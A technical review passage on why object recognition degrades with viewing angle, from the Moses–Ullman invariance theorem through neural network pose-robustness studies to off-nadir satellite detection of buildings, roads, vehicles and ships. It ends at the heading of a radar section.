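Some early recognition programs identified faces by applying the same fixed relations between facial features to every face. A universal version of this idea would be a formula that gives one value for all views of an object and different values for different objects, whatever the objects are. In 1992, Moses and Ullman proved in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* that no such formula exists, because any formula that gives one value across all views of each possible object must give every object the same value.

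Their proof treats an object as a set of points in space, and an image as the flat pattern the points make when projected along parallel lines, which is close to how a satellite images a vehicle. If two objects produce the same image from some direction, the formula must give both the same value, because the image is its only input. Now describe a truck and an aircraft by 100 points each, and turn one into the other by moving one point at a time. At each step the other 99 points stay where they are. From a camera looking along the line between the moved point's old and new positions, both positions land on the same spot, so the objects before and after the move look identical. The value therefore stays the same at every step, and after 100 steps it is the same for the truck and the aircraft. (If one object has more points than the other, a camera looking along the line between two points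 merges them into one, which links objects with n points to objects with n − 1.)

Moses and Ullman show that the formula is still constant even if it is allowed to fail from up to about 14% of viewing directions, assuming that it fails from similar directions for very similar objects. A formula that also uses brightness is constant too, at least for objects made of small matte patches, if it has to ignore changes in both view and lighting.

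### Ways round the proof

The proof relies on the 99 intermediate shapes, part truck and part aircraft, which nobody will ever photograph. A system that only has to recognise a known list of objects can ignore them. Basri and Moses (1999), in *When is it Possible to Identify 3D Objects From Single Images*, show that two different objects share at most one view, unless one is a stretched or sheared copy of the other. With 40 vehicle types, each type therefore has at most 39 directions from which its image could also show another type, and an image from any other direction identifies it.

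This assumes the software locates every point exactly and knows which part of the object each image point belongs to. In a real image, differences smaller than a pixel disappear, so the directions close to an ambiguous one are ambiguous too.

A structural rule such as symmetry can also restrict the objects, even when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose a truck's wing mirrors are 2.5 m apart and its headlights 2 m apart. Both pairs lie straight across the truck, so a slanted view shortens both distances by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 1.25. Moses and Ullman prove that an invariant formula for symmetric objects can use only such ratios. At 0.5 m per pixel, the two distances are at most five and four pixels, and an error of half a pixel in each puts the ratio anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6. In a view from the side, the truck blocks its far mirror and headlight from sight. Requiring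 only a general resemblance between objects is too weak a restriction. Moses and Ullman show that for the class of all objects close to some typical shape, such as all faces close to an average face, the only invariant formula is again a constant.

Several images of the same object remove much of the ambiguity. Take one image of the 3 m truck from the east and one from the west, both at an incidence angle of 30°. The top corner shifts 1.7 m in each image, in opposite directions, so its two positions are about 3.5 m apart, and the height follows:

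height = separation / (2 × tan 30°) = 3 m

Two images with known camera angles determine the position of every point that appears in both, but a person or program must first match the corners in one image to those in the other. This matching is hard when the images show different sides of a vehicle, and impossible if the vehicle drove away between the two shots.

### What the theorem means for a trained network

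A neural network's weights depend on the objects in its training set, so the function it computes is not universal in the theorem's sense. Moses and Ullman call methods that depend on the set of objects "model-based". Their proof rules out a network that learns invariance from some objects and then applies it to objects of any shape, but it does not rule out a network that recognises 40 vehicle types from every angle. If the training set shows a launcher only from the right, the network can recognise it from the left only by using some regularity, such as the launcher's symmetry or its likeness to vehicles that the network has learned from both sides.

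A network also doesn't need to build an explicit 3D model. Breuel (2007), in *View Based Methods can achieve Bayes-Optimal 3D Recognition*, considers a system that only compares a new image with stored flat views and gets one distance score for each. He proves that this system can match the lowest error rate of any system that builds 3D models, with no more training views. An image of k points is a list of 2k coordinates, and its distances from 2k or more stored views determine those coordinates, much as distances to several known landmarks determine a ship's position. For 20 points, 40 stored views in total across all objects are enough. The scores therefore contain all the information in the image, so the right rule for combining them can achieve that lowest error rate. Breuel proves that this rule exists, but not that training will find it.

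### Ranges of angle and the boundaries between them

An object's appearance doesn't change at a constant rate as the camera moves. If the truck is treated as a plain box on the ground, the image from most directions above it shows the roof and two of the four sides. There are four ranges of such directions, one for each corner that can face the camera. Where two ranges meet, the camera lines up with the truck's length or width, and the image shows the roof and one side, which adds four more views. From straight above, the image shows only the roof. These nine distinct kinds of view are called aspects, and an aspect graph is a diagram that links any two that a small camera movement can connect. *Bayesian Inference in Model-Based Machine Vision* (2013) describes the approach as dividing the sphere of viewing directions into sectors "from which the projected topology is invariant", meaning that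 the same surfaces and edges appear and connect in the same way throughout a sector.

A large turn may change little if the view stays within one aspect. Moving the camera's azimuth from 10° to 80° off the truck's nose changes the proportions of the front and the right side, but both stay visible throughout. A smaller turn, from 10° on one side of the nose to 10° on the other, replaces the left side with the right.

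A launch tube raised upright shows this more clearly. In an image at 0.5 m per pixel, a tube 8 m long and 1 m across would look like a disc two pixels wide from straight above. At an incidence angle of 10°, its top appears shifted by 1.4 m, or about three pixels, and the disc becomes a short bar. Going from 40° to 50° only lengthens the bar from 13 pixels to 19.

With coarse pixels, the image changes more gradually at some boundaries. At an incidence of 50°, the truck's newly revealed side does not fill a strip one pixel wide until the camera is 8° past the boundary. Radar images have more boundaries, and sharper ones, because a flat metal panel's echo can disappear after a turn of one degree.

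Aspect graphs explain why a small turn can matter greatly or not at all, but they quickly become unmanageable for real objects. Raising a tube, turning a turret or opening a door changes which surfaces hide which others, so each moving part multiplies the number of aspects. *Bayesian Inference in Model-Based Machine Vision* calls it prohibitive to include moving parts, concealment and variation in an object's dimensions. *Polyhedral Object Recognition by Indexing* (2023) uses a simpler, related method that represents an object by a few characteristic views, each standing for a group of similar ones. The uniform 5° steps of the earlier count are therefore an inefficient way to collect training images, because they produce many near-copies inside a wide aspect and can miss a narrow one.

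### What altered copies of an image can imitate

Neural networks don't start from aspects or surfaces. The image patterns they learn belong to the angles in the training set (and some to the background instead of the object). Developers try to broaden them with augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. The usual alterations imitate some changes of view and miss others:

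| Alteration | What it imitates | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the image | The whole scene turned, with its sun and camera | Visible surfaces; angle between truck and sun |
| Mirroring the image | The other side of a symmetric object, with light and lean mirrored too | Viewing elevation |
| Cropping or shifting | Another position in the frame | The whole view of the object |
| Shrinking or blurring | A larger ground sample distance | Lean and hidden ground |
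| Stretching along one axis | Flat ground seen at a slant | Height, and so the lean of anything tall |
| Changing brightness | Another exposure | Position of shadows |

Nothing in the table reproduces the effect of a change in viewing elevation on an object with height. When the truck is seen from the side at an incidence of 50°, more than half of its pixels show a surface that the vertical image doesn't contain, and rearranging the roof's pixels can't recreate it.

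Experimental results are consistent with the geometry. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 image classifiers on computer-rendered objects in odd orientations. According to a later summary by Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, networks trained on rotated copies did well when an object turned within the image plane but lost accuracy when it turned out of the plane. Augmentation doesn't guarantee reliable recognition even under changes it can imitate. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, cite work by Shifman and Weiss in which leading vision models changed their predictions in up to 40% of cases when an image moved by a single pixel,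 despite training with extensive augmentation.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) drew wide attention to the problem with *Strike (with) a Pose*, which tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background. The classifier was right 83% of the time on 36 ordinary views per object, so the rendering was not the difficulty. When they chose rotations and positions at random, median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3%.

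That figure overstates the problem for most uses. The random poses included overturned buses and objects so far away that they were tiny in the image, and satellites will rarely photograph an overturned vehicle. A second test is more informative about sensitivity. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one angle at a time to find the smallest change that produced an error. The typical value was 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for a turn about the vertical axis. Many of the starting poses were unusual, though, so a classifier may well tolerate larger turns from an ordinary view.

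To try to fix this, Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an older classifier, on its original photographs plus images of the 30 objects in difficult poses. Its error rate on random poses of those 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned new poses of particular objects, and almost none of that carried over to others in the same category. Most categories had only one 3D model, so the network had little chance to learn what different fire trucks have in common from below or behind. Alcorn and colleagues allow that many more objects might help, and Madan and colleagues' finding that a wider mix of objects and angles improves accuracy on unseen combinations suggests the same.

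Ollikka and colleagues tested whether the images themselves make rotated objects hard to recognize. They rendered 51 kinds of object upright and in unusual poses, and asked people and software to choose between two labels for each image, so guessing would score 50%. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects, so the images contained enough information to identify them. When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to 69.8%, close to the networks' accuracy, although people and networks made different mistakes. All the networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs.

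The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images from those that another network, EfficientNet, got wrong. On the rest, people were still almost perfect, and the best of the five networks reached 82%. The same five networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned only 10° from upright, so the smallest turns did little harm.

### Which views are unstable

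Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then used for many tasks, increasingly including satellite work. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined nine of them. Their main data were 8,200 household objects, each rendered from 72 directions 5° apart, for a total of 590,400 views. For each view, they measured how much a model's internal description of the object changed between that view and its neighbours, and they labelled the 3% of views with the largest changes as unstable.

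The unstable views fell into two groups. In an accidental view, the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. An unfamiliar view shows the object plainly, but from a direction that is probably rare in the training data. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's descriptions and tested it on objects that were not in its training set. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 94% on stable views, 80% on unfamiliar ones and 71% on accidental ones. On a second collection, of real photographs, the averages were 97%, 88% and 75%. Some loss was to be expected, because the researchers had picked the views for being unstable in those same models.

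Accidental views result largely from geometry, and different models had some of the same ones, with an overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. For unfamiliar views the overlap was only 0.12, so a tester can't use one list of difficult angles for every model. Overhead imagery also has accidental views, such as a wind turbine's tower seen from straight above.

Lilova and colleagues measured how performance changes with the size of the turn. They used photographs of real objects in 15 categories, from sofas to toy dragons, and sorted them by how far the camera had moved from its starting position, in 15° steps up to 90°. Instead of training the seven models they tested, they stored each model's descriptions of small patches from labelled images. To outline an object in a new image, the software looked up the 30 most similar stored patches for each new patch and combined their labels. The scores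 are average overlaps with the true outlines (IoU), with the background counted as a sixteenth category:

| Model | Labelled views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | Labelled views at 0° only |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

When the only labelled views were at 0°, every model did worse, and performance fell fastest over the first shifts of angle. The largest loss came between 15° and 30°, and performance fell more slowly after that. In its worst step, DINOv3 lost about 2% of its starting score, while TIPS lost 11%. The DINO models learn from unlabelled images by matching altered versions of the same picture, and Lilova and colleagues suggest that this keeps their descriptions of small parts more consistent. The models differ in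 other ways too, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. The task was also outlining, which tolerates more error than telling two types of truck apart.

### Larger models and vision-language models

In Abbas and Deny's tests, networks trained on very large datasets generally did substantially better on unusual poses. The average network lost 29.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the best, trained on about 300 million images, lost 14.5. Larger datasets usually also contain more angles, so the gain may come more from variety than from size. But among the five networks in a later comparison by Ollikka and colleagues, neither the design nor the amount of training data made much difference.

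Scores varied far more among vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. In the same two-label test from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects, about as well as people. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.8%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, which was below the average for vision networks. Gemini's result shows that software can recognise everyday objects from odd angles. Including the two labels in the question may have helped, since a model can check each against the image, and an analyst looking for an unknown vehicle has no such shortlist.

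Newer tests mostly involve harder tasks than naming one object. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a series of images of a robot doing a task, then one more image, and asked how much of the task was complete. When the last image came from a different camera position, GPT-5's error rose from 14.6 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale, but it put the stages in order equally well. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, the error rose from 16.8 to 30.9 and the ordering became much worse. Training specifically for the task let a model with only 3 billion weights reach an error of 15.2 from the new position, lower than GPT-5's.

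*MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests reasoning about the layout of a 3D scene. From a single view, every model scored below 34% accuracy. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since one image can leave a layout ambiguous. With several views, all eight newer models improved, by 25.5 percentage points on average. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), both open and proprietary models still had particular trouble matching objects between views, which the height calculation for the truck requires.

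The most striking figures come from models that control robots, because a robot that misjudges a position fails at its task. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which changes to the camera cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%.

### Training that includes depth and camera position

Most vision models learn from separate pictures and are never trained to relate two views of the same thing. A newer group learns from sets of images of one scene, and is trained to predict how far away each pixel is and where each camera stood. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested one such model, VGGT, on a task it had not been specifically trained for. Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the model had to pick out the different object. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, VGGT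 scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which learns from separate pictures, scored 28.5.

VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so both models start from the same kind of image description, and the large difference between them comes from what VGGT's later stages learned to do with it. This difference is the best evidence that training can produce something close to viewpoint invariance for arbitrary shapes. The result is consistent with Moses and Ullman's theorem because VGGT compares images directly instead of reducing each one to a fixed value. This also means VGGT would need a reference image of every candidate vehicle before it could identify one.

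Gains on practical tasks are smaller. *G³VLA (2026)* adds geometric information to the training of a robot-control model. With 16 camera positions in training, the standard model succeeded in 86.1% of trials from those positions and 80.6% from eight new ones. The geometric version reached 89.1% and 87.0%, which narrows the gap from 5.5 points to 2.1. The standard model's gap was already modest, probably because 16 positions left few large gaps between them. (Supplying the viewing angle as an input is a related remedy.)

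Ordinary vision models also contain more information about viewpoint than their recognition errors suggest. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered pairs of coloured spheres and moved the camera while keeping the centres of both spheres on the same pixels. Ding fitted linear formulas to estimate the viewing direction from the internal values of eight existing models, using one set of camera positions, and tested them well outside that set. For seven of the models the error stayed within 6–8°, against 90° for guessing. A small network that used only measurements of the objects and their shadows was just as accurate inside the range, but its error rose to 63° outside it. The models' own training data may have included similar views, so only the formulas were certainly extrapolating. The formulas also failed on shapes whose appearance depends strongly on elevation, and the pattern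 shared by all the sphere scenes did not hold for scanned real objects.

### From everyday objects to overhead images

Satellite recognition is easier than these experiments in one respect, because vehicles and buildings stand upright and the camera is always above them. Even at 45° off-nadir, the line of sight from a satellite 770 km up meets the ground at 38° above the horizontal. The range of elevations is therefore much smaller than in Alcorn and colleagues' test, which covered the full sphere of poses.

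The problem is harder in other respects. Objects in satellite images are much smaller, and tilting the camera reduces their detail further. Everyday photographs show many trucks from the side but few from above, so a model trained on them has seen few examples of the view that satellites usually capture. None of these experiments used radar.

Recognition may also decline in a different pattern in satellite images. Lilova and colleagues found the steepest losses at the first shifts in angle, but they moved the camera around objects at close range. In a satellite image, the lean of a tall object grows slowly at first and then quickly as the incidence angle increases. For the 3 m truck, it grows by 0.8 m between 0° and 15°, and by 2.2 m between 45° and 60°.

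An experiment with computer-generated cattle comes closest to the overhead case, because it varied elevation and kept everything else fixed. In *MOO*, Grolleau, Chaouch and colleagues (2026) rendered 1,000 cows with identical bodies but different coat patterns, each from 128 directions ranging from slightly below the animal to almost straight above. They trained models to match images of the same cow using 500 of the cows, and tested them on the other 500. Models trained on high views and tested on low ones did better than models trained on low views and tested on high ones. A camera above the animal shows its back and parts of both flanks, so a high view shares some surface with almost every other view. Matching became harder when the camera was less than 30° above the horizontal, where views have less surface in common.

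For a satellite at 770 km, 30° above the horizontal corresponds to about 51° off-nadir, so only the most slanted of the Atlanta images lie beyond that limit. The exact angle may not apply to vehicles, because their shapes differ from coat patterns. The asymmetry is more likely to hold for vehicles because it has a simple geometric cause. If it does, the Air Force system, which learned from oblique images, had to generalize in the harder direction.

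## How accuracy falls with viewing angle in optical images

The cow experiment changed only the camera's position. SpaceNet MVOI, the Atlanta dataset, comes close to this with real satellite images, because the satellite took all 27 views within minutes and the views share one set of building outlines. According to Weir and colleagues, nobody had yet tested how such changes of view affect object detection in overhead images.

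### Five set-ups and three bands of tilt

Weir and colleagues sorted the views into three bands: 11 near-vertical views up to about 25° off-nadir, seven oblique ones between 25° and 40°, and nine very oblique ones from 42° to 54°. They used four models in five set-ups. TernausNet and YOLT are specialised for overhead images, while U-Net and Mask R-CNN are general-purpose models. Mask R-CNN appears twice, once outlining buildings and once drawing boxes around them. With all 27 views in the training set, the F1 scores were:

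| Model | Output | Near-vertical | Oblique | Very oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TernausNet | Outlines | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| U-Net | Outlines | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Mask R-CNN | Outlines | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Mask R-CNN | Boxes | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| YOLT | Boxes | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The best model, TernausNet, scored 0.62, similar to results from earlier building-mapping competitions. The five set-ups' scores fell by 59–85% between the first angle band and the last. The set-ups that drew boxes were also at a disadvantage at every angle, because the researchers compared their upright boxes with the buildings' true outlines. A square building at 45° to the image edges fills only half of its box, so even a perfect box has an IoU of 0.5 and counts as a miss.

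### Harder images and missing views

All five set-ups had trained on every band, so missing views can't explain these losses. To measure what missing views cost, Weir and colleagues also trained TernausNet on one band at a time:

| Tested on | Trained on all views | Trained on near-vertical | Trained on oblique | Trained on very oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-vertical | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
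| Oblique | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Very oblique | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The model trained on near-vertical views falls from 0.59 on its own band to 0.04 on very oblique images, a loss of 0.55. But a model trained on very oblique images reaches only 0.27 on them, so most of that loss would remain even with the right training views. The loss splits into two parts:

harder images: 0.59 − 0.27 = 0.32

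missing views: 0.27 − 0.04 = 0.23

In the middle band, the same model scores 0.32, and a model trained on that band scores 0.44. Harder images account for 0.15 of the total loss of 0.27, and missing views account for the other 0.12. In both cases, a little over half of the loss comes from harder images.

The split depends on how much TernausNet could learn from nine very oblique views. A better model might score well above 0.27 on them, and more of the loss would then be attributed to missing views. The all-angle model scored 0.22 on very oblique images. Using that score instead would attribute 0.18 of the loss to missing views and 0.37 to the remainder. The earlier drop to 0.04 happened even though the training images included the usual rotated, mirrored, zoomed and brightened copies.

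Missing views lower accuracy even more in the opposite direction. The model trained on very oblique images scored 0.13 on near-vertical ones, compared with 0.59 for a model trained on near-vertical images. Its score was half what it achieved on very oblique images, even though near-vertical images are easier. One likely reason is that all the very oblique views look north, so every roof leans north of its base. A model trained only on those views can learn to draw the outline well to the south of the roof, which is wrong when the camera is overhead.

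These figures only partly support the asymmetry found with the cows, where models trained on high views did better on low ones than the other way round. As with the cows, the near-vertical model kept more of the attainable score on oblique images (73%) than the oblique model did on near-vertical ones (39%). But the difference almost disappeared between the oblique and very oblique bands (48% and 52%), and between the near-vertical and very oblique bands, the low-view model did slightly better (22% against 15%). The bands had different numbers of training views, so small differences mean little.

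### Why the slanted images are harder

Part of the difficulty comes from the labels, which mark the ground a building stands on. A house 6 m high and 12.5 m across spans 25 pixels at 0.5 m per pixel, and most buildings in the dataset are about that size or smaller. At 10° off-nadir, its roof appears shifted by 1.2 m, so a perfect outline of the roof has an IoU of 0.83 with the label. The IoU drops to 0.5 at about 31°, and beyond that the outline counts as a false alarm. At 54°, the roof appears shifted by 12.9 m and no longer overlaps the base.

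Differences between neighbourhoods fit this explanation. From near-vertical to very oblique views, the all-angle model's score fell by 0.41 in dense residential areas and 0.37 in sparse ones, compared with 0.30 in urban areas and 0.28 in industrial areas. A house can lean by its full width in an image, while a low, wide warehouse leans by only a small part of its width. Trees probably also hide more of the houses. Some of the "harder images" loss is therefore a loss of positional accuracy, and accuracy would fall less than these scores do for someone who only needs to know that a house is there.

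### A score for generalisation

Weir and colleagues summarised performance on unseen angles in a generalisation score, G. For each band that a model did not train on, they divided its F1 by the F1 of the same type of model trained on that band, and then took the average. For the TernausNet trained on oblique views:

G = (0.23/0.59 + 0.13/0.27) / 2 ≈ 0.44

The published value is 0.43, and rounding could explain the difference. A score of 1 would mean that training on the wrong band does not reduce performance. Averaged over the three training bands, G was 0.42 for TernausNet and 0.78 for the outlining version of Mask R-CNN. Weir and colleagues suggest that the specialised model may be fitted too closely to features of particular views.

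Dividing by the attainable score corrects for the difficulty of the images, but it also hides poor performance. A model that scores 0.07 on very oblique images when trained on them, and 0.06 when not, would have a ratio of 0.86 and still be almost useless. Mask R-CNN scored only 0.07 on very oblique images even when trained on all views, so its high G doesn't make it the better choice for them.

### Light, direction and pixel size

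Accuracy also varies with the direction of view, not only with the off-nadir angle. When the 27 views are ordered by off-nadir angle, many neighbouring views look in opposite directions, and scores dip at the south-looking ones, which show the shaded sides of buildings. Models trained only on north-looking oblique views did particularly badly on south-looking images. Weir and colleagues attribute this to light and shadow, though they note that these models also had less training data. Another possible cause is that 19 of the 27 views look north, so even the model trained on all angles had fewer shaded façades in its training data.

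All nine very oblique views look north, towards sunlit walls. Very oblique views of the shaded side would probably score lower than the 0.22 for these nine.

Slanted images also have coarser pixels, but pixel size explains little of the fall in accuracy with angle in this dataset. Weir and colleagues reduced every view to 1.67 m per pixel, the resolution of the most slanted one, and trained and tested TernausNet again. It scored 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22 in the three bands, against 0.62, 0.43 and 0.22 at the original resolutions. The model still did far better on near-vertical images than on very oblique ones, even though the near-vertical images had lost most of their detail.

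The labels may have helped here. Specialists drew them on the sharpest view, so a model trained on coarse images still learned from precise outlines. A later competition, SpaceNet 7, used images with pixels of about 4 m. IQT, the investment organisation for US intelligence agencies whose researchers helped create the Atlanta dataset, credits labels more detailed than those images with helping the winning model find very small buildings.

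### How far the Atlanta results reach

The experiment covers one city on one winter day, with one type of object and models from 2019 or earlier. The all-angle model failed almost completely in Las Vegas, which shows that training on many angles is not enough to prepare a model for a new city. Weir and colleagues tested the model in no other new city, so they could not tell whether Las Vegas was unusually different.

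The sizes of the losses may therefore differ in other places or with newer models, but the geometry behind them is the same in every city. Buildings viewed at an angle appear to lean, and their walls hide what is behind them.

### Later results on the same images

A public competition on the Atlanta images produced stronger building detectors. Topcoder, the platform that ran it, reports in *The Challenge Defined* that the best entry found 90% of buildings larger than 105 m² but only 20% of those smaller than 40 m². South-looking images were again difficult. The top five entries used different network designs, yet more than 80% of the buildings were found by either all five or none of them. This suggests that the images and labels limited detection more than the weaknesses of any particular model did.

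*Improving Building Segmentation for Off-Nadir Satellite Imagery* (Hao, Baireddy and colleagues, 2021) reports F1 scores of 0.78, 0.74 and 0.64 for the three bands. These are not directly comparable with the earlier scores of 0.62, 0.43 and 0.22, because they are based on correct pixels and the earlier ones on whole buildings. If a model places the 12.5 m house 4.5 m from its true position, 64% of the outline's pixels are still correct and the pixel F1 is 0.64. The IoU is 0.47, so the same outline counts as a complete miss in the building F1.

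Hao and colleagues also drew new labels for test images beyond 40°, because the old ones no longer matched what the images showed. Their model takes the off-nadir angle and pixel size as inputs, but this explains little of the difference, since a version without those inputs scored 0.78, 0.74 and 0.63. The two sets of results are compatible, because models can mark much of the built-up area in a very oblique image even when they fail to put separate buildings in the right place.

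Roads are a useful comparison because they lie flat, so their labels stay aligned at every angle. Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues mapped roads in the same 27 views in *Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles* (2020). They scored each predicted network by comparing travel times along its fastest routes with those in the true network, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. A model trained only on the most vertical view scored 0.57 near vertical and remained reasonable up to about 25°, then dropped sharply. A model trained on all views stayed above 0.5 up to 36° on the north-looking side and 32° on the south-looking side, but fell to about 0.2 at 53°.

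Van Etten and colleagues found that scores fell by 65% for roads and 91% for buildings between near-vertical views and 53°. They suggest that context helps with roads, because a road hidden behind a building usually continues on the other side. Roads also don't appear to lean as buildings do, which is probably another reason for their smaller loss. That loss was still large, so displaced labels can't be the only problem with very oblique images. The all-angle road model also matched the specialised models in every angle band, but for buildings the specialised model scored higher on very oblique views (0.27, against 0.22 for the all-angle model).

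### Buildings in other cities

Newer work separates finding a roof from finding the ground beneath it. Li, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DragOSM*, built a dataset of 179,265 buildings in 41 cities and split its test images into near-vertical and off-nadir groups. Four of the models they compared had these F1 scores:

| Model | Roofs, near-vertical | Roofs, off-nadir | Ground outlines, near-vertical | Ground outlines, off-nadir |
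|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| HRNet | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| OBM | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| PolyFootNet | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Roof scores barely changed, while scores for ground outlines fell by 0.03 to 0.08. The two groups of images don't show the same places, so this comparison is less controlled than the Atlanta one. It still suggests that, at the tilts in this dataset, a larger tilt has little effect on how well models recognise buildings and mainly increases errors in their estimates of how far the buildings lean.

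The losses are much smaller than in Atlanta, perhaps partly because the tilts are milder. Buildings can lean fairly little even in datasets of slanted views. *ObliCity*, by Li and colleagues, reports that more than 60% of the roof-to-ground shifts labeled in OmniCity, one of the earlier datasets with such labels, are under 10 pixels. By comparison, the 6 m house would shift by 26 pixels at 54°.

Placing the base correctly remains hard for current models. On BONAI, a set of slanted satellite images of Chinese cities, LoDEOT reached an average precision (AP50) of 54.6% for ground outlines, the best of the end-to-end methods that Li and colleagues compared in October 2026. AP50 combines a detector's precision at different levels of recall, with the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. LoDEOT's average error in the shift was 5.2 pixels, or 1.6–2.6 m at BONAI's resolution. An error of that size matters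 little for a factory but would matter more for a truck, which is about that wide.

### Vehicles, aircraft and ships

The evidence for smaller objects is less direct. The RarePlanes experiment did not settle how off-nadir angle affects accuracy for aircraft. Some designers avoid oblique views. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) describes a small satellite that finds aircraft in its own images and keeps its camera pointed straight down while imaging to prevent oblique distortion. This gives up the flexibility that operators gain by tilting their cameras.

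Much of the material on vehicles and boats comes from drones. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) presents 10,004 drone images with 443,592 labelled objects, taken either straight down or at 30° below the horizontal, a slant that a satellite reaches at about 51° off-nadir. The researchers note that an object's direction is easier to define from above, and that the link between its direction and its appearance is more ambiguous at the slanted angle. Of the 22 detectors they trained on images from both angles, the best reached an AP50 of 46.9%, but only 21.2% when a correct detection required an overlap of 0.75. These scores combine both angles, so they don't isolate the effect of tilt. The collection also has 227,751 cars but only 434 ships, so its overall results are weak evidence about ships.

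Viewing angle is still an open problem, and *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) lists it among the main difficulties, along with altitude and weather. Altitude matters because it changes an object's size in the image. With a fixed field of view, a car seen from 150 m is one-thirtieth as wide in the image as it is from 5 m. *TDBench* (2025) tested vision-language models on simulated scenes with cycles, cars and larger vehicles, viewed from heights in this range, and accuracy generally fell as the camera rose.

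### Why pixel size matters more for ships

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (September 2026), a study of ship detection, seems to contradict the Atlanta resolution test. The researchers took 47 satellite scenes with more than 24,000 labelled ships and simulated worse cameras by adding blur, noise and larger pixels. For each combination, they separately trained three small detectors that could run on board a satellite.

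Pixel size had the most consistent effect. Going from 1 m to 2 m per pixel lowered AP50 by an average of 6.7 percentage points for one detector, YOLOv5s, and 5.0 for another, YOLOX-S. The third detector did worse with larger pixels in 22 of 23 matched comparisons. Moderate blur or noise often made little difference, but severe blur and noise together lowered accuracy the most. At 2 m per pixel, that combination reduced the AP50 of YOLOv5s from 29.7% to 16.6%. The researchers did each training run only once, so differences of a few points between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

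The ship study did not vary viewing angle, so it compared the effect of pixel size only with those of blur and noise. Weir and colleagues tested whether pixel size could explain the fall in accuracy with viewing angle. Changing the pixel size lowered their near-vertical score from 0.62 to 0.59, a small effect compared with that of viewing angle.

Object size probably explains much of the rest. If a detector places its box one pixel too far to the side, the IoU for a boat 2.5 m wide is 0.43 with 1 m pixels and 0.11 with 2 m pixels. For the 12.5 m house at 1.67 m per pixel, the IoU is still 0.76. Weir and colleagues mention earlier work in which detectors found cars and other small vehicles more easily after software had sharpened the images. Their resolution test is therefore poor evidence that coarse pixels are harmless for a truck, which is about as wide as the boat.

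### Sun elevation and season

The Atlanta images contain only one sun position, so they can't separate the effect of a low sun from other causes. SpaceNet 7, in which competitors tracked buildings through time, offers a hint about that effect. IQT reports a change-detection score of 0.30 for an example at 20° latitude and 0.09 for one at 40°. It suspects that stronger seasons, longer shadows and poorer light at the higher latitude explain the difference, but left proving this to later work.

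The geometry makes this plausible. At noon on the winter solstice, the sun is about 47° above the horizon at 20° north and 27° at 40° north, so the shadow of a 6 m house lengthens from 5.7 m to 12 m. The longer shadow covers three pixels of about 4 m each. But the two examples show different places, and given the Las Vegas result, a difference between places is an equally good explanation. The RarePlanes experiment, which found effects of both hour and season, is somewhat stronger evidence because it removed one condition at a time.

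### Current foundation models

A single ranking of models can mislead when several conditions change at once. *RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven foundation-model entries and two conventionally trained models on five satellite datasets with simulated defects such as lost resolution, altered brightness and noise. The models' ranking under lost resolution largely reversed under altered brightness. The model that takes resolution into account was the most robust to coarse pixels but the most sensitive to brightness changes in satellite products. The same defect could hurt one model and help another.

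These image defects don't include the effects of a changed view, where tall objects appear to lean and hide the ground behind them. But a slanted image taken in winter can have both coarser pixels and different brightness, and the model that works best with coarser pixels may work worst with different brightness.

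## How accuracy falls with viewing angle in radar images

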